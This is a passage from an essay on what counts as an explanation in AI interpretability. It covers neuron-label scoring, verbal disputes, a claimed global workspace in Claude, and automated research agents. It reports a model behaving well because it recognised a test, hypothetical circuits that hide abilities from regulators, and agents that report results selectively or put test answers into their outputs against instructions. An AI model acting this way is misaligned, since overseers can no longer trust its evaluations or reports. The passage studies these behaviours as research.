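Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view with a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, which says that scientific theories are probably close to the truth because their many accurate predictions about new cases would otherwise be a miracle. They first apply the argument to neural networks, which also predict new cases well, and conclude that the networks' internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of those networks. If an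 explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

The first step is plausible for networks such as OthelloGPT, which represents the board. It is less plausible for networks that rely on memorised answers or unreliable rules of thumb, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such networks exist. The second step works only if few wrong explanations would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that passed their tests on one tiny network, so passing such tests doesn't show that an explanation is the only right one.

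Research on networks trained to perform group operations, such as adding hours on a clock, gives each side some support. According to Barez and colleagues, one team proposed an explanation of these networks in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third, which included Jaburi, then showed that both were incomplete and combined them in a broader account. Someone who believes in ur-explanations can say that the researchers were getting closer to one. Barez and colleagues conclude more cautiously that even careful explanations are only the best the current evidence supports.

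Even if a network contains an explanation, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which the model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that people with enough time and the right tools can understand all, or at least most, of what is important to a network's behaviour. They don't argue for the conjecture, but ask others to prove or refute it. If it is false, researchers will sometimes have to choose between an accurate explanation and one that people can follow.

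### Explanations as answers to questions

The main alternative in philosophy, set out in Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which always involves a contrast. "Why did GPT-2 write 'Mary'?" could mean "Why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" or "Why 'Mary' and not 'the'?" Wang and colleagues' circuit explains only why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" and not "John".

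In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which a person tries to make something understandable to an audience. A good explanation for an engineer who knows what an attention head is may be a poor one for a job applicant who wants to know why the software rejected them.

Even on a pragmatic view of this kind, an answer can satisfy its audience and still be bad because it is false. For example, a company might tell the applicant that the software ignored their employment gap when it didn't. Many true answers are available, though, and the purpose of the question helps us choose between them.

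This is closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position than it first appears, since they also think the best explanation depends on the goals of the person asking. The remaining dispute is whether all the good answers are parts or summaries of a single underlying account. If they are, two contradictory explanations of the same computation can't both be right, and researchers should keep looking. If they aren't, researchers could keep both explanations and use whichever suits the question.

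### Judging explanations by what they help people do

Google DeepMind's team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it adopted a pragmatic position because it was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe and measures progress towards it with a proxy task, which is a test on today's models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first.

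In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for testing interpretability research on concrete tasks. His team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

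The researchers understood little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, but they still needed to be right about what the direction did. If it also encoded some of the model's general caution, subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Control over a model therefore can't fully replace a true explanation, at least when researchers use that control to find out how the model would otherwise behave.

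The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a better argument for proxy tasks. The researchers spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but they couldn't say what a lower error meant unless it was zero. They learned more by testing predictions about what autoencoders would be useful for. For example, they expected probes built on autoencoder items to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

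A proxy task can itself measure understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind also counts making any prediction that could turn out to be false as such a task, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. It warns against optimising too hard for any one task. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

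The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but argues that people should judge that work by its results on tasks too. Drawing on a 2025 piece by Gao, Barez and colleagues describe the opposing view. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future models, because a dangerous process could be in the part nobody understands. They would start with loose measures of whether an explanation is faithful and adopt stricter ones as methods improve.

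The two groups disagree partly about which risks matter most. Someone has to think of a failure before designing a proxy task for it, so proxy tasks are weakest against failures nobody has imagined. A complete explanation would cover those failures too, but nobody has one for a large model. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Until explanations are much more complete, ambitious research can't rule out hidden failures either, and results on proxy tasks are a reasonable way to decide which methods to use now.

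### Scoring a label for a neuron

A widely used score shows how much the judgment of an explanation depends on the choice of test. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of texts from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

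Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose, in an invented example with one activation per text, that a neuron responds strongly to the word "diamond" and weakly to baseball, and GPT-4 labels it "gemstones". The top five texts all mention diamonds, with activations of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8. The five random texts mention neither gemstones nor baseball, and their activations are all 0. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for the first five and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.99, even though the label omits baseball.

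Now suppose researchers test the same label on 40 texts, half of which mention a gemstone.

| Texts | Number | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention diamonds | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Mention another gemstone | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Mention baseball | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Mention none of these | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation falls to 0.07. The neuron responds to only 2 of the 20 texts the label covers, a precision of 10%. The label covers only 2 of the 6 texts the neuron responds to, a recall of 33%.

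The original test would rarely catch this error. If 1% of texts mention a gemstone other than diamond, the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that responds only to "2000" but whose label also covers "2001".

They then tested 300 real labels that scored at least 0.8, a score only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each label, they used new sentences containing things it covered and other sentences that activated the neuron. Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Within this group, labels with higher scores weren't more accurate, though the scores had little room to vary.

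Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's output. In one task, the model had to continue "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with a verb in the past tense. The researchers replaced the activations of the neurons whose labels best matched the relevant concept with those neurons' activations from a different sentence. On most tasks, this changed the output about as often as doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by comparing activations directly with the words in the task had a much larger effect, so useful neurons did exist, but the labels were a poor guide to finding them.

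The first test is less decisive because its result depends on what a label is taken to mean. Huang and colleagues took a label to mean that the neuron responds to everything the label covers and nothing else, and they counted any activation above zero as a response. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of what activates the neuron strongly, so a label can meet their standard and fail the stricter one. The weaker standard is enough for someone looking for ideas about what a neuron does, but not for ruling out a dangerous behaviour.

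The wording of labels can also be ambiguous. Over 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations. That would make labels more precise, but fewer people could read them.

Labels for items in Heap and colleagues' random networks often scored well too, which is another reason to doubt this kind of score. But the method is still in use. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a standard process that largely follows Bills and colleagues, in which a high score "confirms the hypothesis". They also warn that an item with a clear, plausible meaning may have no effect on what the model does.

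### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions, with several possible measures for each.

| Dimension | What researchers check | One proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a part's importance score matches its real effect | Correlation between scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the parts account for | Share of prompts on which replacing the parts has a meaningful effect |
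| Stability | Whether results survive changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance lost without the parts, or kept with only the parts |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

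They say a strong method should do well on all five dimensions and that researchers should report all the results, including unfavourable ones. This would make it harder to hide a weakness behind one good score. But they give no rule for weighing the dimensions against each other, and acknowledge that the measures aren't uniquely correct and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

Results can conflict even within one dimension, such as causal validity, which includes both sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the model's performance with only the chosen parts working, divided by its normal performance. Necessity is 1 minus the same fraction with those parts removed. Wang and colleagues' full circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its Name Mover Heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because the backup heads take over when they are removed. Whether that low figure counts against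 calling the heads part of the mechanism depends on whether someone wants to know how the model normally does the task or how to stop it from doing so.

To judge whether an explanation is stable, researchers have to decide which changes shouldn't affect it. Barez and colleagues list new random seeds, paraphrases and small changes to a method's settings, but some settings of a circuit search also change what the circuit has to explain.

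Completeness and human interpretability often conflict, because a longer explanation usually covers more of the behaviour and is harder to follow. Suppose people can predict a model's answers 60% of the time without help. A short explanation that names 12 attention heads accounts for 70% of the behaviour and raises people's accuracy to 85%. A long one with 300 parts accounts for 95% but raises their accuracy only to 65%. The short explanation is better for staff who need to anticipate the model's answers. An auditor looking for hidden failures has more reason to want the long one, even if checking it takes months.

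## How to tell a conceptual choice from a technical one

Before two people try to settle a disagreement about an explanation, they need to know whether one of them has the facts wrong or they only mean different things by "explains". Another experiment can help with a factual disagreement, but if they only mean different things, they need to agree on a definition. Three tests can help them tell which kind of disagreement they have.

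### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The answer is yes if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and no if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they can disagree only about what the phrase means.

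Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To detect one, he suggests banning the word and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. The dispute is probably verbal if they can't, and at least partly about something else if they can. When each side has its own definition, they can replace the word with two new terms, marked 1 and 2, one for each definition.

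For example, did the Qwen-3 models plan their couplets? Let "planned₁" mean that an early representation of the ending changes the words before it, and "planned₂" that it changes them in a way that suits the ending. The two research groups that proposed these definitions could agree that the models mostly planned₁ their couplets but didn't plan₂ them, which would leave no disagreement about Qwen.

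Makelov's and Wu's groups disagree over an "illusion" in GPT-2 small. If both gave up the word, they would still disagree about whether the MLP layer contains signals that cancel out on ordinary sentences. Chalmers would call this dispute partly verbal, because they also expect different things from an explanation.

Even when a dispute is merely verbal, researchers have to choose a word to publish, and readers who weren't part of the discussion will take it in its everyday sense. Declaring the dispute over would seem to be the right response, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, but it doesn't settle which word to publish.

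### Asking what more data would do

The second test is whether more data, judged by standards both sides accept, would settle the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ended its line of verse with an injected word 70% of the time. If the 25 poems gave 50 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. A thousand runs would narrow this range to between 67% and 73%, so the number of runs is a technical choice. Whether a line ending in "hare" should count as a success for "rabbit" is a conceptual choice, because more poems would not settle it.

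Researchers have to agree on the standards first, because data can look decisive to someone who has already picked a definition. For example, a probe that reads the coming rhyme at the line break is proof of planning only if planning requires nothing more than having that information early.

The third test is whether the wording of the claim would change if the choice went the other way. This shows which choices matter to a reader, but it doesn't separate conceptual choices from technical ones, since either kind can change a claim. For example, whether to count GPT-2's backup heads as part of its name-choosing mechanism is a conceptual choice that changes the number of heads in the circuit, but not the claim that the model works by removing duplicated names. In the Othello experiments, describing discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white changed the main claim from a nonlinear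 representation of the board to a linear one.

### Replacing a vague word with an exact one

Researchers who write down a test for "plans" or "knows" are doing what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing a vague term with an exact one for a particular purpose. His example in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) was zoologists replacing the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one. The narrower concept is more useful to zoology because a larger number of general statements are true of the animals it covers.

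Carnap wanted the new term to be exact, to lead to useful generalisations, to be as simple as these aims allow, and to stay close enough to the old term to replace it in most uses. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

These requirements often conflict. Nainani and colleagues' definition of planning is exact and allows comparisons between models, but it leaves out the weighing of alternatives that people expect of a planner. Defining a model's belief as its usual answer is simpler still, but it is further from what people mean by "belief". Which of these losses researchers can accept depends on what they need the definition for.

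Explication misleads readers when researchers test the exact term but report the result with the vague one. A reader who sees that a model "plans" cannot know that the researchers mean less by the word than people usually do.

### Whether the line exists

W. V. Quine gave the best-known objection to sorting questions in this way. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he denied that anyone had found a sharp line between statements that are true because of language alone and statements whose truth also depends on fact. He accepted that truth in general depends on both, since "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, but also if "killed" meant "begat". But he argued that scientists test their beliefs together, and that when a prediction fails they can revise any of them, including the ones they had treated as definitions.

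Some researchers treat the idea that features are directions as a hypothesis about networks, while others treat it as a definition of "feature". When GPT-2 was found to represent the days of the week in a circle, a researcher could reject the hypothesis or widen the definition. Either response was consistent with the data, but the finding gave researchers a reason to change what they meant by "feature".

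The objection rules out a sharp line, but a difference of degree is enough to sort choices. Quine himself pictured beliefs as a web, with some near the edge, where experience affects them directly, and others further in. A team deciding what to do next needs to know only whether an experiment or a discussion of definitions is more likely to end the disagreement. The questions of how many poems to run and whether "hare" counts are far apart on that scale, and "features are directions" is somewhere in the middle. Chalmers goes further and argues that we can rebuild a version of the distinction Quine rejected from the way people resolve verbal disputes.

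### A global workspace in Claude

A claim that Anthropic announced in July 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*, is a good case for all three tests. The research behind it is by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to put into words. For each layer, they computed

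J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

This measures how a small change in the activation h at token t affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combined with the weights that turn the final layer into word scores, it gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation that points along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. An activation's J-space component is the part that the researchers can rebuild from a few of these directions, usually at most 25. This component never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in activations.

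They then replaced one direction with another. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. In another experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

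The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues call representations workspace-like if the model can report them, activate them on instruction, reason with them and reuse them in many tasks, but doesn't need them for routine processing. They don't claim to have found everything the theory attributes to the brain.

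Anthropic also published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, list four conditions that characterise the theory.

| Condition | What the experiments on Claude found |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | No evidence of clearly separate modules |
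| The workspace has limited capacity | About 25 directions active at once in the middle layers |
| Its contents reach every module | The same swap, such as France for China, can redirect different tasks, but only 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer |
| Its current contents influence what enters next | Earlier steps in a calculation affect later ones, but nobody knows how information gets in |

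Suppose we ban the word "workspace". People could still agree that Claude has a small set of representations it can report and reason with, and that nobody has shown that separate modules share them. If they then argued about whether this is a global workspace, they would be arguing only about the word. But Butlin and colleagues also ask whether the accessible representations share mechanisms or become accessible in unrelated ways, which is a factual question. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token to later ones. When they switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported injected concepts 9% of the time instead of 54%. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might copy only fragments of the J-space.

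More data would help with that question, and has already helped with another. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, wrote in their first draft that the Anthropic team had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The team later added an experiment in which they gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activation varied smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it settled close to one country or the other.

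Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the brain's workspace depends on loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Everyone accepts this, but whether something without loops can be a workspace is mostly a conceptual question.

The workspace's capacity depends on what counts as one item. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any one layer. The figure of 25 is higher because related directions are active together. After the word "shark", for example, the directions for "whale" and "ocean" were also active. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items, so Claude's capacity is much larger than a human's if we count directions, but may not be if we count ideas.

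The word "automatic" raises a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if the model can do it without the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needs the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need it is informative only if "automatic" is defined independently, for example as describing tasks that people do without deliberate thought. The researchers say that the two definitions only partly match.

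Someone who thinks a workspace requires modules would have to retitle the paper to say that these representations share some functions with a global workspace. The number of directions allowed in the J-space matters less. The researchers call it somewhat arbitrary and used different values in different experiments, so another value would probably leave the title unchanged.

The choice of theory matters most. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. But for Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something means having it enter the workspace, so a reader who accepts their theory can infer consciousness from a workspace without further experiments. A rival theory holds that consciousness requires recurrent loops, which seems to rule out consciousness in a standard transformer, whatever its J-space contains.

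### When the word carries a judgement

Calling a circuit "deceptive" describes it and suggests that someone should remove it. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, and lying as telling someone something false that you don't believe. For example, a footballer's feint is deception but not lying, and the falsehoods in a novel are neither.

Both definitions require mental states that language models may not have. Williams and colleagues discuss a weaker definition, which counts a model as deceptive if it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead users. This definition is easier to apply, but it does not depend on the model's internal states, which interpretability researchers hoped to use to detect deception.

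The table shows how the usual definition of deception applies to the three circuits that Williams and colleagues imagine, assuming that a model can have the intention the definition requires.

| What the circuit does | Does it cause a false belief? | What Williams and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a regulator's checks and hides an ability such as writing malware | Yes, if the regulator concludes that the model lacks the ability | Remove it |
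| Withholds the home addresses of public figures | Not unless the model pretends not to know them | Keep it and perhaps strengthen it |
| Withholds a diagnosis and sends the person to emergency care | Not unless the model pretends to have no diagnosis | Keep it and make sure it detects emergencies accurately |

A tool that labels any concealment of information as deception would flag all three circuits. The usual definition may pick out only the first, so the choice of definition helps separate the circuits to remove from the ones to keep, but it can't settle every case. If the second circuit makes the model say that it doesn't know an address, the model is deceiving the user by the usual definition, but a developer could still reasonably keep the circuit because the user has no right to the address.

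Banning the word helps show where the normative choice begins. Two developers might agree on what the medical circuit withholds, how many users it sends to emergency care and how many of them needed to go. If one still wants to remove the circuit because patients have a right to the diagnosis, the two disagree about what patients are owed, not about what "deceptive" means. Williams and colleagues suggest more specific questions for such cases, including how much the concealment harms the person, whether it is for their own good, and what they had reason to expect from the model.

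The test has a limit here, because the developers might be unable to say what they disagreed about if they also had to give up words such as "right", "harm" and "good". Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and warns that it doesn't mean a moral dispute is only about words.

He also notes that some words still influence people even after they have distinguished the words' senses. Whether a community counts an act as torture can change how people feel about it, and "deceptive" has a similar effect. Suppose a company's policy is to delete every circuit that its interpretability tool labels deceptive. If the tool uses the broad definition, the company will delete the circuit that protects people's addresses and the one that sends patients to hospital, even though nobody decided that it should.

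## How AI research agents settle these choices today

Haklay and colleagues built their circuit-explaining agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, and tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already described. The circuits perform tasks such as choosing between two names, predicting the year a war ended, completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. Together they have 143 parts, nearly all of them attention heads.

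### The agent and its judge

The researchers told the agent which head to study and gave it 20 sentences from the task and some initial measurements. The agent could check which words the head attended to, which next words its output favoured, and how patching the head changed the model's prediction. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, listed a few hypotheses and chose the next experiments, giving a reason for each. It stopped when it was ready to write a final description. In total it made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per part.

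Initial results showed one of GPT-2's Name Mover Heads attending to the recipient's name. The agent suggested that the head might identify recipients, find "the other person" regardless of the verb, or just follow word order. The agent tested these ideas on new sentences, such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". Its final report described a "human recipient identification" mechanism that doesn't respond to companies.

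Claude then grouped the heads by function using the written descriptions and evidence, without running new experiments. GPT-5 scored the results by matching each description to a published one. The agent came fairly close to the human accounts but usually didn't match them perfectly.

A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of measurements for 10 sentences and had it write a description in a single pass, so Claude chose no experiments. But the score covers only the final description. As Haklay and colleagues point out, the agent gets no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences. The result therefore doesn't show that designing experiments is useless.

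### Who decided what the labels mean

The agent made few of the conceptual choices itself. People had already made most of them in the published papers and the prompts, and the judge made another.

| Question | Who settled it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads belong to the mechanism? | The researchers, using published circuits | For GPT-2's name task, 18 heads, without the backup heads |
| What is a head's function? | The researchers, in the agent's prompt | One role that covers most of the task's sentences |
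| When does a head help? | The researchers, in the agent's prompt | When patching it makes the right word less likely |
| Can a head be left ungrouped? | The researchers, in the grouping prompt | No, every head must go in a group |
| What is the right description? | The published papers | Whatever their authors wrote |
| What counts as a match? | GPT-5 | Whichever published description it picks |

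The rule about patching shows how a prompt can hide a disputed question. Under this rule, if patching a head has no effect, either the head doesn't influence the word or the patch carried the same information as the original. The rule leaves out the possibility that other heads compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do. An agent following it could report that a redundant head does nothing, and it would apply the same rule to every head. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about automated pipelines, where one model can repeat a systematic error across everything it explains.

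Two descriptions can also be matched even when they disagree. Wang and colleagues found that Name Mover Heads copy the name they attend to. The agent agreed that its head promotes the recipient's name, but concluded that the head carries information about position rather than about which name it is. GPT-5 would probably still match this description to the Name Movers, because no other published group fits better. The paper prints the prompts for the agent and the grouping step but not the one for GPT-5 as judge, so readers can't check how it was told to treat such differences.

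The agent's prompt includes instructions to mention important exceptions and to separate correlations from tested causes, but none to say what the agent means by "function" or whether another meaning would have changed its description.

### When the published label is in doubt

The agent disagreed with the published description of head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head". The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts. This evaluation used the published label as the correct answer, so any other description would count as a mistake.

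The 42% figure comes from general text, so it doesn't show whether the label fits the head's role in the name task. According to the published account, the head's role in that task is to copy information about the first mention of the subject to the next word, where induction heads use it. Checking this would require the same measurement on sentences from that task. The agent's own experiments didn't show the pattern consistently either.

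The published papers themselves give the same head different labels in different tasks. The table shows some examples from GPT-2 small.

| Head | Choosing a name | Predicting an end year | Completing an acronym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 2 | Previous token | Not in the circuit | Fuzzy previous token |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Induction | Not in the circuit | Information bridge |
| Layer 6, head 9 | Induction | Year identification | Not in the circuit |
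| Layer 8, head 11 | Not in the circuit | Year identification | Letter mover |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | Not in the circuit | Letter mover |

In both tasks, the head in the last row may just copy whatever it attends to. In that case, "name mover" and "letter mover" describe the same function, unless a function is defined by the head's role in a task. Haklay and colleagues chose this task-specific definition when they asked the agent to explain each head's role in a given set of sentences.

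Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. An earlier study had labelled 40 of the circuit's heads "value fetchers", meaning they retrieve the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Twenty-eight attended most to the correct object in less than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%. A head could still help retrieve the object while attending mostly to something else, so the label isn't necessarily wrong.

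### Remembering the published answer

An agent can also match a published account by recalling it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about GPT-2's name circuit without giving it any measurements, it named every head in five of the six published groups. It also added two heads to a group that doesn't include them in the published account. But when Claude analysed the same circuit as an agent, it never said it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and it still got some heads wrong.

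Claude said it didn't know the circuit for objects in boxes, but it guessed a procedure much like the published one. An agent's correct answer is therefore weak evidence that it discovered anything through its experiments.

To test whether the agent was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its measurements with shuffled copies:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

When noise was added to the measurements, accuracy on the name task changed little until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the single-pass system. Noise would have made no difference if they had ignored the measurements, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

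The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary" and α is 0.7. "Mary" still gets at least 24%, while the shuffle gives at least 56% to a random word. If that word changes from sentence to sentence, an agent that compares several sentences can still work out that the head attends to the name.

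The test also can't show where the agent got its categories. An agent might remember that the circuit contains name movers and induction heads, then use real measurements to decide which head is which. That agent would also fail when given noise, even though it had adopted the published categories without considering others.

### A score that needs no published answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate groupings without comparing them with human ones. It treats two heads as having the same function if swapping their weights barely changes the model's predictions. They swap the weights that control where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that control what the heads write. The distance between two heads is the average change in predictions from these two swaps. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads are close to others in their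 own group and far from heads in other groups.

On GPT-2's name task, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On four of the five tasks where the researchers used this score, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones. But on the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one (0.30 compared with 0.16), although it was the best of 15 attempts at grouping only eight heads.

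Under this score, two heads count as doing the same thing if they are interchangeable on 40 examples of one task. Heads in different layers might do the same job but fail this test because they receive their information in different forms, while heads that hardly affect the output could pass it despite doing quite different things. A group of heads also gets the same score whether the agent calls them "name movers" or "recipient identifiers", so the score can't replace a check on the agent's descriptions. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

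### Whether internal tools help agents audit models

Agents also use interpretability tools to look for hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that tools with access to activations raised an agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. The best tools that used only the model's text did better than any that used activations. Results also vary with the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three methods that used the model's internals helped an agent find planted racial biases, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding age biases.

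One explanation is that the model's outputs may already contain what the agent needs. *Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains its own behaviour faithfully, prompting the model works at least as well as any of the internal methods.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An agent read transcripts of such behaviours and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations didn't improve its predictions.

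The tools' output usually included both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but not how they were related. One tool's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The agent had to work out whether the concept caused the behaviour, and the tools' output was sometimes misleading.

This result also depends on what counts as an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that researchers can test by editing prompts, not an account of a model's internal computation. They also excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. A tool could fail their test and still reveal something true about how Gemma processes code.

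### What agents leave out of their reports

None of these studies measures how often agents disclose their conceptual choices. The closest evidence is about which results they report. Barez and colleagues, citing Luo and co-authors, warn that models may report positive results selectively. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah set out to test whether systems that automate machine learning research try several methods on the test data and report only the best. If 20 useless methods each have an independent 5% chance of looking successful, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will.

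An agent could do the same with definitions, testing a model against five definitions of planning and reporting only one that the model met. Every experiment might be sound, but readers wouldn't know that the model had failed under other definitions.

The papers an agent learns from are also selective. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems could make publication bias worse, because they can't retrieve negative results that nobody published. This argument describes a risk and doesn't measure how agents behave. In interpretability, an agent can read that an attention head is a "previous-token head" but may never see the other labels researchers tried and rejected.

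Agents can also exploit a definition that researchers give them. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design statistical models for tables of data, and counted a model as interpretable if a language model could answer questions about its predictions from a printed description. Some agents put the answers to the test questions in the description, although the researchers had told them not to do this in place of building a model. The researchers caught this by testing the descriptions on new questions.

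Other descriptions raised the conceptual question of how closely a description has to match what the model does. For example, one design printed a simple equation but made its predictions with a more complicated formula. The agent settled whether the equation was a fair description of the model when it wrote the code. The prompt also told agents not to pause to ask a person whether they should continue.

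Expert review or a close reading of an agent's logs may catch some of these problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on questions from unpublished papers, and those papers' authors reviewed the results. The researchers also read the full logs and found that agents had violated instructions, so telling an agent to state its definitions wouldn't guarantee that they appear in its report.

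## Whether AI research agents should flag conceptual choices for human review

Reviewers can find some of an agent's unstated definitions by reading its logs, but this is slow work, and agents could do part of it by pointing those definitions out. A flag is a marked note in a research report, addressed to a human reviewer, that names a conceptual choice, lists the alternatives and explains what would change under each. Few researchers have discussed flags for interpretability directly, so the case for them has to draw on work about related problems. It needs five premises:

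1. The claim depends on a conceptual choice.
2. The evidence does not settle that choice.
3. Some readers would act differently if the choice went another way.
4. People should make the choice, or at least see it.
5. Flagging the choice costs less than the errors it prevents.

### Testing the premises

Many interpretability claims depend on a conceptual choice, and Mahale showed that defensible settings can lead to different statements about the same behaviour in GPT-2. But some choices, such as whether to count GPT-2's backup heads, don't change the main claim. An agent can check whether a choice matters by rewriting its claim under the other definition.

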